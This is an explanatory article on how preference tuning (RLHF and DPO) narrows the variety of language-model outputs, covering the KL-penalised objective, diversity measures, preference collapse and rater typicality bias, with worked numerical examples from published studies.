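# Preference tuning for helpfulness and the range of what language models write

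## How preference tuning works and how the range of outputs is measured

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People, or models used in their place, compare outputs and mark the better one, and further training shifts the model towards the kind of output they favoured. "Better" usually means more helpful in general. The method did much to turn text predictors into usable assistants, but it also seems to reduce the variety of what they write. If a tuned model answers the same request sixteen times, the answers tend to resemble one another more than they would have before tuning. Researchers disagree about the cause, and some doubt that much of value is lost.

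### From base model to assistant

A language model starts out as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It learns from a very large body of writing how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next after any given passage. To write, it picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a different text each time.

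A model trained to predict text may not do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. In one test, they prompted both models in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments, a reasonable prediction because assignments often come in lists. InstructGPT wrote the story. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this difference between predicting text and following instructions an objective mismatch. They also explain that developers cannot train directly on the user's aim, because a person who wants a funny reply, for example, has no formula for funniness.

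The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. But good answers take a long time to write, and most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they couldn't write either. So the contractors also ranked between four and nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine outputs produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

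Those judgments train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. The link between scores and judgments is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to one prompt. Then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score leaves these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some raters' choices and tested them on other raters, the models picked the preferred answer only 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4%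 for the raters they were trained on.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

expected reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

The reference model is normally the SFT model from which tuning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since tuning began. This average is multiplied by β and subtracted from the reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used β = 0.05, so an answer that has become a hundred times likelier loses 0.05 × ln 100, or about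 0.23 points of reward. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.23-point lead corresponds to raters splitting about 56 to 44.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. First, a reward model is only reliable on text like the text it has scored before, so the language model should not stray too far from it. Second, the penalty is supposed to preserve variety by preventing mode collapse, the concentration of a model's outputs on one or a few kinds of answer. Loss of range was therefore a known danger, and the standard method already includes a term meant to guard against it.

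Direct preference optimization (DPO), which the same paper introduced, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues rearranged to express an answer's reward as β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so putting the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that involves only the language model itself. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. Because the model doesn't have to generate anything during training, DPO takes less compute and is simpler to run.

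Ouyang and colleagues' raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 with over a hundred times as many parameters. Later recipes add more stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an openly documented model family. Olmo 3 goes through SFT on more than two million examples, then DPO on 200,000 or more pairs, then reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, on tasks whose answers a program can check. If a finished assistant produces a narrow range of outputs, preference tuning is therefore only one possible cause.

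### What raters judge under the name of helpfulness

OpenAI published part of the instructions it gave InstructGPT's raters, which is rare; most such documents never leave the laboratory. Raters were to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps the user solve the task, and the instructions illustrate this with six kinds of behaviour:

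- writing in clear language
- answering the question the user meant, even if the user put it badly
- remembering that "football" and "the president" mean different things in different countries
- asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing
- not rambling or repeating the question
- not inventing context that nobody supplied

In borderline cases, raters were to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them with the task.

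This guidance suits a help desk, but none of its six examples concerns originality, voice or surprise. The largest category in OpenAI's sample of user prompts, at 45.6%, was "generation", which includes requests for stories, advertisements and rap lyrics. A rater comparing two stories had to either apply some other standard or judge them by criteria suited to customer service. OpenAI used the published version of the guidance for the final evaluations, where truthfulness and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. While collecting the training data, it had told raters to put helpfulness first.

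The raters' choices went into one score, whatever standards they applied. Lambert's lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, from a course on RLHF, lists what a reward model has to compress into that score: honesty, tone, format, length and taste, as well as the rater's culture and the layout of the rater's screen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if they meet a few conditions, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert argues that preference data meet essentially none of these conditions. People change their minds while labelling, and the framing of a comparison sways them.

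A score that combines many qualities can also reward a quality nobody asked for. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to a textbook on RLHF, Lambert shows two answers to the question of what RLHF is, one from an SFT model and one from the same model after DPO. The SFT answer is four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO answer contains similar information but adds numbered points, bold labels and separate lists of applications and challenges. It is also much longer, although the developers used a version of DPO that corrects for length. Many raters like long answers because they look thorough, so a model that learns from their average preference becomes wordy, even if the instructions discourage rambling.

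### What "range" can mean

The most direct sense of range is variety among repeated answers to one prompt, which Kirk and colleagues call per-input diversity. They drew 16 outputs from a model for each of 500 prompts, scored the variety within each set, and averaged the scores. This kind of range matters to anyone who asks a model for ten plot ideas to choose from.

Kirk and colleagues measured variety across prompts separately, by taking one output for each of the 500 prompts and scoring the variety of the pooled set. A model can have one kind of variety without the other. If it always gives the same answer to a given question, it has no per-input diversity, but its answers to 500 different questions may still have nothing in common. Another model might write sixteen different poems about a goldfish, yet use cheerful rhyming quatrains for every poem on any subject. A single user may never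 notice this habit, but an editor reading submissions from hundreds of users would soon notice it.

Range can also mean room for qualities that a summary or a list of criteria leaves out. Here are two invented answers to the prompt "Write a short scene in which a man returns a borrowed ladder."

> Tom had kept Frank's ladder for eleven years, through the quarrel over the fence and the long silence that followed. When he finally carried it back across the road, Frank looked at the ladder, then at him, and put the kettle on. Some things, Tom realised, had never been about the ladder.

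> The ladder was Frank's, so it went back on the Tuesday. Frank's wife held the gate. She said he'd have wanted it kept dry, and Tom said it had been, mostly, and they both looked up at the gutter. Two rungs still had his paint on them, the green he hadn't liked.

A summary of the first scene, "returning a ladder ends an old quarrel", keeps most of it, and the scene's last sentence states the moral. "A man returns a ladder to a widow" is just as accurate a summary of the second scene but leaves out almost everything in it. The reader learns of Frank's death only from the grammar of "he'd have wanted", Tom admits something small by saying "mostly", and it is unclear which of the two men disliked the green. A checklist that required a clear conflict, a change in the main character and a resolution would pass the first scene and fail the second. Readers may still prefer the first. A critic can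 explain the second scene's merits afterwards, as the sentences above do, but it is hard to state them beforehand as a criterion that would pick out other good scenes.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected real verdicts on texts, such as prizes, acceptances and readers' votes, and tried to predict them by three methods. The first used programs that check countable features of a text. The second added written criteria, which a language model applied. The third trained a model directly on the texts and verdicts. To predict whether an academic paper will gather many citations, for example, a program could check that "the experiments are reproducible", and a language model could apply the written criterion "it compares itself with appropriate baselines", but a model may have to learn elegance of presentation from examples.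 The articulability gap is the margin by which the directly trained model beats programs and written criteria together. Spangher and colleagues do not equate this gap with tacit knowledge, the philosophers' term for what people know but cannot say. They claim only to have ruled out a number of other explanations.

This kind of range is independent of variety in the ordinary sense. A model could write sixteen ladder scenes with sixteen different plots and end every one with its moral.

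### Measures of variety

The oldest measures count words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a set of outputs divided by the total number of n-grams. "The cat sat" and "the cat slept" contain four two-word runs, three of them different, so they score 0.75. Longer texts contain more repetition, which lowers the raw score, so Kirk and colleagues used a version that corrects for length.

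Tevet and Berant (2020) showed in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* that word counts measure diversity of meaning poorly, because different words can carry the same meaning. They asked crowd workers for sets of replies to a question about what somebody had missed in the first twenty minutes. Some workers had to vary the content of their replies, while others had to keep the content the same and vary the phrasing, with replies such as "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". Counting distinct n-grams did not distinguish the two kinds of set. Human judges were able to tell them apart, and did so substantially better than every automatic measure in the study.

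Most current work measures variety in meaning with embeddings. A second model converts each output into a list of numbers, which serve as coordinates that place texts with similar meanings close together. The score is the average distance between pairs of outputs. Kirk and colleagues add a logical measure that uses a classifier to decide whether sentences from two outputs imply or contradict each other, and more contradictions count as more variety.

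The choice of measure can reverse a finding. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers scored 0.80 for variety of wording, up from 0.23 in the base model. But embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the tuned model used a wider vocabulary to tell more similar stories. Scores also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. A lower temperature gives more uniform text. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and Kirk and colleagues at 1, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

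Average embedding distance has known weaknesses. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, catalogued 21 embedding-based measures and tested them on collections of 10,000 items, varying one property at a time: how many categories a collection contains (variety), how evenly the items are spread over them (balance) and how different the categories are from one another (disparity). Average pairwise distance, the most popular measure in the field, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Sets of sixteen outputs differ from collections of 10,000, so the result does not discredit the tuning studies, but it is a reason to use more than one measure. Embeddings also capture little of the range that summaries miss. They would probably place the two ladder scenes close together, since both are about a man, a neighbour's household and a ladder.

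An effective number is easier for most people to interpret than an embedding distance of 0.20, because it expresses variety as a count of equally common, wholly different outputs. For example, a model that writes stories about estranged brothers might produce reconciliations 60% of the time and final partings 40% of the time. The probability that two randomly drawn stories are of the same kind, called the collision probability, is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The effective number of kinds is the inverse, 1/0.52, or about 1.9. If tuning shifts the proportions to 90% and 10%, the collision probability rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 and the effective number falls to about 1.2. A plain count of kinds would be two both before and after tuning, even though nearly one in five batches of sixteen stories would now contain no partings.

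| Split between two kinds | Collision probability | Effective number (from collisions) | Effective number (from entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60/40 | 0.52 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90/10 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The last column shows a variant that starts from Shannon entropy and gives rare kinds more weight. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) applies it to the factual claims that models make about a topic. Both versions require sorting the outputs into kinds first. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) avoids this by using the similarities between outputs, so two texts with a similarity of 0.8 count as about 1.4 texts. By this score, Karouzos and colleagues' sets of sixteen outputs contained about 3.4 effective outputs for the base model and about 1.8 after all the tuning.

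These numbers don't show how much variety a model should have. An arithmetic question, for example, should get the same answer every time. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, propose dividing a model's collision probability by that of the people it is supposed to represent, such as survey respondents. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the people do, and a ratio below 1 means it varies too much. Short stories have no agreed population for comparison, which is one reason the argument over fiction has been hard to settle.

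There are four main views of the narrowing. The first is that the training objective itself causes it, because a weak KL penalty lets most of the probability shift to the highest-scoring outputs, even when every score is accurate. The second is that raters have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer familiar text to equally good but less familiar text, and reward models learn this bias from them. The third is that there is an articulability gap, so tuning towards written criteria removes qualities that readers value but nobody has managed to write down. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that the loss is overstated, because much of the variety in a base model's outputs consists of mistakes and failed attempts that no user would want back.

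## The view that the training objective itself narrows outputs

If this view is right, neither more careful raters nor a more accurate reward model would restore a model's range, because a narrow set of outputs would best satisfy the training objective. The argument rests on a short piece of algebra, and much of the dispute is about how closely real training follows it.

### The distribution that training aims at

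Write π(y) for the probability that the tuned model gives answer y to some prompt, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability of the same answer. The RLHF objective, expected reward minus the KL penalty, is then

E[r(y)] − β × E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

where E is the average over the tuned model's answers. Taking −β outside the average moves the reward into the second logarithm:

−β × E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

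That logarithm now contains the reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward. These products don't sum to one over all possible answers. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is now −β × KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z, and training cannot change the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when the tuned model π equals π\*. DPO has the same ideal solution because Rafailov and colleagues derived its loss from this formula.

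Z drops out when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* on this ratio. Because β divides the reward gap inside an exponential, a weak penalty turns small differences in reward into very large differences in probability. With β = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies an answer's probability relative to its rival's by about seven. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the same lead multiplies it by more than 10⁴³. If two answers have the same reward, tuning leaves their ratio unchanged. An answer that was fifteen times rarer than an equally good rival in the reference model will still be fifteen times rarer after tuning, whatever the value of β.

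### How a 60/40 preference becomes 98/2

Suppose that 60% of raters prefer story ending A to ending B, and that the reference model writes the two equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an accurate reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41 points. The tuned model's odds of writing A are then 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1 the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model writes A 60% of the time, which matches the raters' split. At β = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it writes A 98% of the time.

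| β | Odds of A over B, equal start | Share of A | Effective number of endings | Share of A if the model began with 10% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 1.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 1.7 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% | 1.03 | 86% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% | 1.00 | 99.7% |

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general version for two outcomes. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, its probability in the ideal tuned model is proportional to π_ref × p^(1/β). They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, so training raises p to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split among raters becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

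Slocum and colleagues point out that this narrowing also reduces a model's ability to solve problems. They imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates will work. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly use coordinates at least once in sixteen attempts. A model trained at β = 0.1 uses them in only 1.7% of attempts, so its chance of using them at least once in sixteen is about one in four.

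One explanation attributes the narrowing to the KL penalty, even though the penalty is meant to protect variety. On this account, the penalty both rewards the model for spreading its probability over many answers and penalises it for writing things to which the reference model assigns low probability. A single β sets the strength of both, so developers can't encourage more spread without also tying the model more closely to the reference model. The proposed remedy is to give each its own coefficient. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to reward maximisation itself and treats the penalty as a counterweight. This seems the better description of the cause. With no penalty, the best strategy is always to give the top-scoring answer, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. The penalty weakens this effect, but not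 by much at the usual settings.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to conclude that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The mathematics is correct, but that probability can be as low as one in a million, and a user who asks for ten story ideas will almost certainly not see an idea that unlikely.

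### The pull of the starting model

In the last column of the table, the raters are the same but the reference model wrote ending A only 10% of the time. At β = 1, the tuned model matched the raters exactly when the reference model wrote both endings equally often, but here it writes their favourite ending 14% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. It shows that the tuned model reproduces the raters' preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model gives every valid answer the same probability, which no real language model does. In the extreme case, if the reference model almost never gives one of two answers, the tuned model almost never gives it either, however many people want it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. It occurs even with an "oracle" reward model, which represents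 human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias either.

To find out how uneven reference models are, Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers to the same prompt from two openly available models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer nearly all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and so shrinks rapidly as the text grows.

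That explanation makes the measurement weaker evidence of lost range. A model is far less likely to produce a particular 300-word defence of rent control than a particular 100-word attack on it, but it may still defend rent control half the time, because there are vastly more ways to write the longer text. Range depends on the total probability of all the texts that take a given view or use a given plot, and comparing two texts is weak evidence of those totals. However, the same algebra applies to the totals: if all texts of two kinds have the same reward, and one kind was much rarer than the other before tuning, it stays much rarer afterward.

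Tuning can also widen a model's range. In the last column, the model initially wrote ending B 90% of the time. At a β of about 0.18, the reward offsets this initial preference, and the model writes each ending half the time. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this kind of crossover in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. Two of them had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, and the reference model gave more probability to the one with the lower reward. The formula predicts a crossover at β ≈ 0.132, and the more probable of the two outputs after training did change between β = 0.15 and 0.10. Below the crossover, range shrinks again as the initially rarer output with the higher reward becomes dominant.

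### Many raters, one score

The 60/40 example had only two endings, so a single score could represent the raters accurately. With three or more, it may not. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a reward model trained on pooled judgments from people who want different things ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others.

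Suppose 100 raters compare three story endings. Sixty rank reconciliation first, an ambiguous ending second and a parting third, and the other forty rank them in the opposite order. Reconciliation wins 60% of its comparisons, the ambiguous ending 50% and the parting 40%. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these results puts adjacent endings about 0.27 points apart. If the reference model wrote all three equally often, the ideal tuned model at β = 0.1 would write reconciliations 93% of the time, ambiguous endings 6% and partings 0.4%, although 40% of raters liked the parting best.

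A Borda count also does not account for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. For a minority, the information decides whether they can afford college. The reward model gives each mild preference against the grants the same weight as each urgent one in favour, so tuning suppresses the information. They also show that pooling is harmless under some conditions. If the raters' differences are the same kind of random noise for every answer, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. They acknowledge that giving more weight to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

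The effect shows up in real preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and tested reward models on "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments preferred the harmful answer on 3.7% of these prompts, and the model trained only on helpfulness judgments did so on 52.4%. A model trained on the combined data, with no record of which standard each judgment used, did so on 25.1%. Pooling the judgments determines which answers rank highest and by how much, and β then determines how much probability is left for the others.

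### Reversing the penalty

A popular explanation attributes mode collapse to the direction of the KL divergence. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers, so it only lightly penalizes dropping answers the reference model used to write. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and heavily penalizes dropping any of them. Textbooks therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". *Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the narrowing of reasoning models to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL.

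GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this. The textbook contrast holds for a model too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks. A model flexible enough to match the target will reach it with either direction of KL, so the result depends on the target, which also changes when the penalty is reversed. With forward KL, the ideal probability of an answer becomes β × π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to one. As β shrinks, Λ approaches the highest reward and the highest-reward answers receive nearly all the probability. Answers with equal rewards again keep the ratio of probabilities they had under π_ref.

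Their conclusion that both directions specify concentrated targets is right, but the forward target is much less concentrated. In the 60/40 example with β = 0.1, the model writes ending A 89% of the time under the forward formula, compared with 98% under the standard penalty. At β = 0.01, ending B still appears in about one story in eighty under the forward formula, but in fewer than one in 10¹⁷ under the standard penalty.

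GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of one, and anything else earned nothing. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. Under the standard method, all runs but one ended up giving only one of the two numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured at the start.

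The experiment shows a large loss of range, but it doesn't fit the theory well. Both numbers had the same reward, so the ideal solution would have kept their starting ratio. A starting model that almost never wrote 2 might explain a run that settled on 1, but not one that settled on 2. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about right-or-wrong rewards in general. As β approaches zero, the ideal target is the starting model with its wrong answers removed, which can be quite varied. Models usually cannot represent this target exactly, and lowering β then makes them collapse onto fewer and fewer correct answers. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) studies the same kind of collapse with β set to zero, so the penalty isn't needed to produce it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* may therefore be right that training reinforces the first good answer it finds and stops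 exploring, even if it is wrong about the cause.

In a test closer to ordinary assistant training, GX-Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen3-1.7B on real user conversations with a reward model, and diversity fell much less. Two standard algorithms lowered embedding diversity from 0.22 to about 0.19, while the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed and variety of wording rose. These results are consistent with the formula, because training can stop well short of the ideal solution, but they show that training toward a narrow target doesn't always make a model's outputs narrow.

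### When training departs from the ideal

Losses that tune a language model directly on ranked answers have the same weakness as reward-model training, because both depend only on the differences between scores. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *ECHO* that this weakness can ruin a model while every ranking measure improves.

Researchers trained Llama-2-7B to rank lists of four responses about driving situations, using a loss that compares the average log-probability per token. After 504 training steps, the model put the right response first in 99.5% of new lists. But when they asked it to write, almost every sample degenerated into repetitions of "textt". A similar breakdown occurred in 14 of the 17 base models they tried.

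They traced the failure to the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes the probabilities of the next token. Training had shifted these states in the same direction for good and bad responses. In the four collapsing runs they measured, the shift lowered the log-probability of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 units per token. A drop of 15 units makes each token about three million times less likely on average. The gap between good and bad responses changed by at most 2.7 units. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it did almost nothing to stop the drift, which eventually made one token more likely than any other. Adding the shift to an unmodified base model reproduced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect from the collapsed model's token scores cut the share of degenerate samples from 100%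 to zero.

Li and colleagues also compared 17 training runs of Llama-2 on a general preference dataset. They measured how accurately each run ranked new pairs of responses, and how often an outside reward model rated its writing above the base model's. The rank correlation between the two was −0.78, or −0.79 with a second outside judge, so runs that ranked responses more accurately tended to write worse. The runs used different losses, so the correlation partly reflects how strongly each loss changes the model. But a similar decline appeared within a single method, SimPO, a relative of DPO that also scores text by the token. The judge rated SimPO's answers above its starting model's 63% of the time after ordinary training, and 34% of the time after three times as much training.

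Standard DPO did not collapse in these tests, and the judge preferred its writing to the base model's 68% of the time, or 66% after three times as much training. The reference model doesn't seem to be the reason, since adding one to the per-token loss didn't prevent collapse. DPO avoided collapse because its loss nearly stops pushing once a good response leads by about 0.3 units per token, whereas the per-token loss keeps pushing until the lead is about 42.

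This failure differs from the one the algebra describes. A model stuck on "textt" can no longer write at all, and the study offers no evidence that milder versions of the same shift make stories more alike. The study is only indirectly relevant to range. The ideal solution describes where training should end up, but a healthy-looking loss does not prove that the model is heading there.

### How much narrowing the formula can explain

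The formula reduces variety only among outputs that receive different rewards. If raters don't care whether a character is called Amelia or Ruth, and the reward model scores both names equally, tuning should leave the names in their original proportions. Yet Slocum and colleagues found that a DPO model, asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, often named the doctor Amelia. It's unlikely that many raters cared about the name. Either the starting model already favoured it, or training had attached a small, accidental reward to it, or training departed from the ideal in some other way.

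Slocum and colleagues make a similar claim about synonyms. They argue that even if raters have no strong preference between two words, the ideal tuned model will use one of them nearly all the time. Under their formula, this depends on the size of the preference and on β. An exact tie stays a tie, but a 51/49 split becomes roughly 60/40 at β = 0.1, which a reader would hardly notice, and 98/2 at β = 0.01. Reward models also make errors, and a small β magnifies a preference created by error as much as a real one.

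Sharpening the majority's preference can be appropriate. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. If A is the better answer and 40% of raters misjudged it, a model that gives A 98% of the time has done what a majority vote is meant to do. The mathematics is the same whether a 60/40 split reflects two legitimate tastes or one correct view and some rater error. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) notes another advantage of the formula. Among all models that reach a given average reward, the formula's ideal model has moved the least from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence. But the paper argues that staying close to the starting point doesn't require a model to cover the full range of acceptable answers.

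The strength of the penalty makes a large practical difference, as the formula predicts. *SuperHF* (2023) tested a related tuning method on the LLaMA model and compared two runs that differed only in their KL coefficient. With a coefficient of zero, the model earned the highest reward but gave nearly identical answers. At 0.35, it earned slightly less reward, and its answers were almost as varied as the base model's. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a stronger penalty increased variety more than a higher sampling temperature during training did. The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal solution as halving β, so a value that preserves variety with one reward model may not preserve it with another.

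Developers also rarely train until the model reaches the ideal solution. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because training still moves the model toward the same target. Without a KL penalty, as in the last stage of Olmo 3's training, there is no single target, because any mixture of correct answers earns the full reward, whether the model always gives the same one or spreads its outputs evenly over all of them. The model's final range then depends on the path training takes and when it stops.

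## The view that raters and reward models favour the familiar

In the ideal solution to the training objective, two answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had before tuning. Yet when asked for jokes, names or opening lines, tuned models repeat a few answers even though many seem equally good. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the rewards were never equal, because the people who judge answers favour familiar text. In one of the paper's examples, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all tell the same joke when asked for one about coffee. If raters slightly prefer the joke they have heard before, even a perfect reward model will learn that preference, and tuning will magnify it.

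### Measuring the bias

The hypothesis comes from cognitive psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to think a statement truer and better written when it is easy to process. These findings make it plausible that raters have a typicality bias, but they don't predict how large the bias would be when raters compare two chatbot answers.

To measure it, Zhang and colleagues needed a number for how typical a text is. They used the log-probability that a base model gives it, and split the reward into two parts:

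r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real quality of answer y, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If raters have no bias toward typical answers, α is zero.

HelpSteer, a preference dataset, has separate human ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to test whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. This means that if one of two equally correct answers is a standard deviation more typical, raters find it more helpful about 59% of the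 time. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α was slightly lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality if one is muddled or stops halfway. A base model will probably assign the worse answer a lower probability, and raters will rightly find it less helpful, so part of the fitted α reflects good judgment rather than bias. The effect is unlikely to be pure chance, but its true size is probably below 0.57.

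Zhang and colleagues also tested four other datasets. Most of these have no separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness, so the team only counted how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one under a base model. They did this for 2,500 pairs from each dataset, using five base models. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where chance would give 50%. They were lowest for TL;DR, a collection of human judgments about summaries, at 51.6% to 56.4%. Zhang and colleagues present all four datasets as evidence about human annotators, but GPT-4 labelled one of them, UltraFeedback, and another, Skywork, mixes human and machine labels.

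Raters seem to break ties often enough for a small bias to matter. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness scores, but that figure doesn't show why. Part of the reason may be as trivial as the order of the answers. Annotators chose the answer shown second about five percentage points more often, although stronger models may have written more of those answers.

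### How a small bias breaks ties

The effect on a tuned model follows from putting the two-part reward into the formula for the ideal solution:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Since exp((α/β) × log π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the two factors of π_ref combine:

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

Without the bias, the exponent is 1. Any positive α raises it, which makes likely answers more likely and rare ones rarer, much as lowering the sampling temperature does.

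Suppose a reference model writes two equally good outputs 60% and 40% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6. The odds of the more common output rise from 1.5 to 1.5⁶, or about 11.4 to 1, so the tuned model writes it 92% of the time. The raters are only mildly biased. The more common output gets a bonus of 0.5 × ln 1.5, or about 0.20 points, which corresponds to raters choosing it 55% of the time. At β = 1, the same bias would shift the split only to 65/35.

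This view could explain why Slocum and colleagues' tuned model so often named the doctor Amelia, if the starting model already favoured the name and the reward rises slightly with familiarity.

The formula in this derivation, however, uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the fitted α applies to the average log-probability per token. The two are the same for a one-token answer, such as a digit. For two stories of 100 tokens each, the average is the total divided by 100, so an α of 0.57 adds only 0.057 to the exponent at β = 0.1, and a 60/40 split becomes about 61/39.

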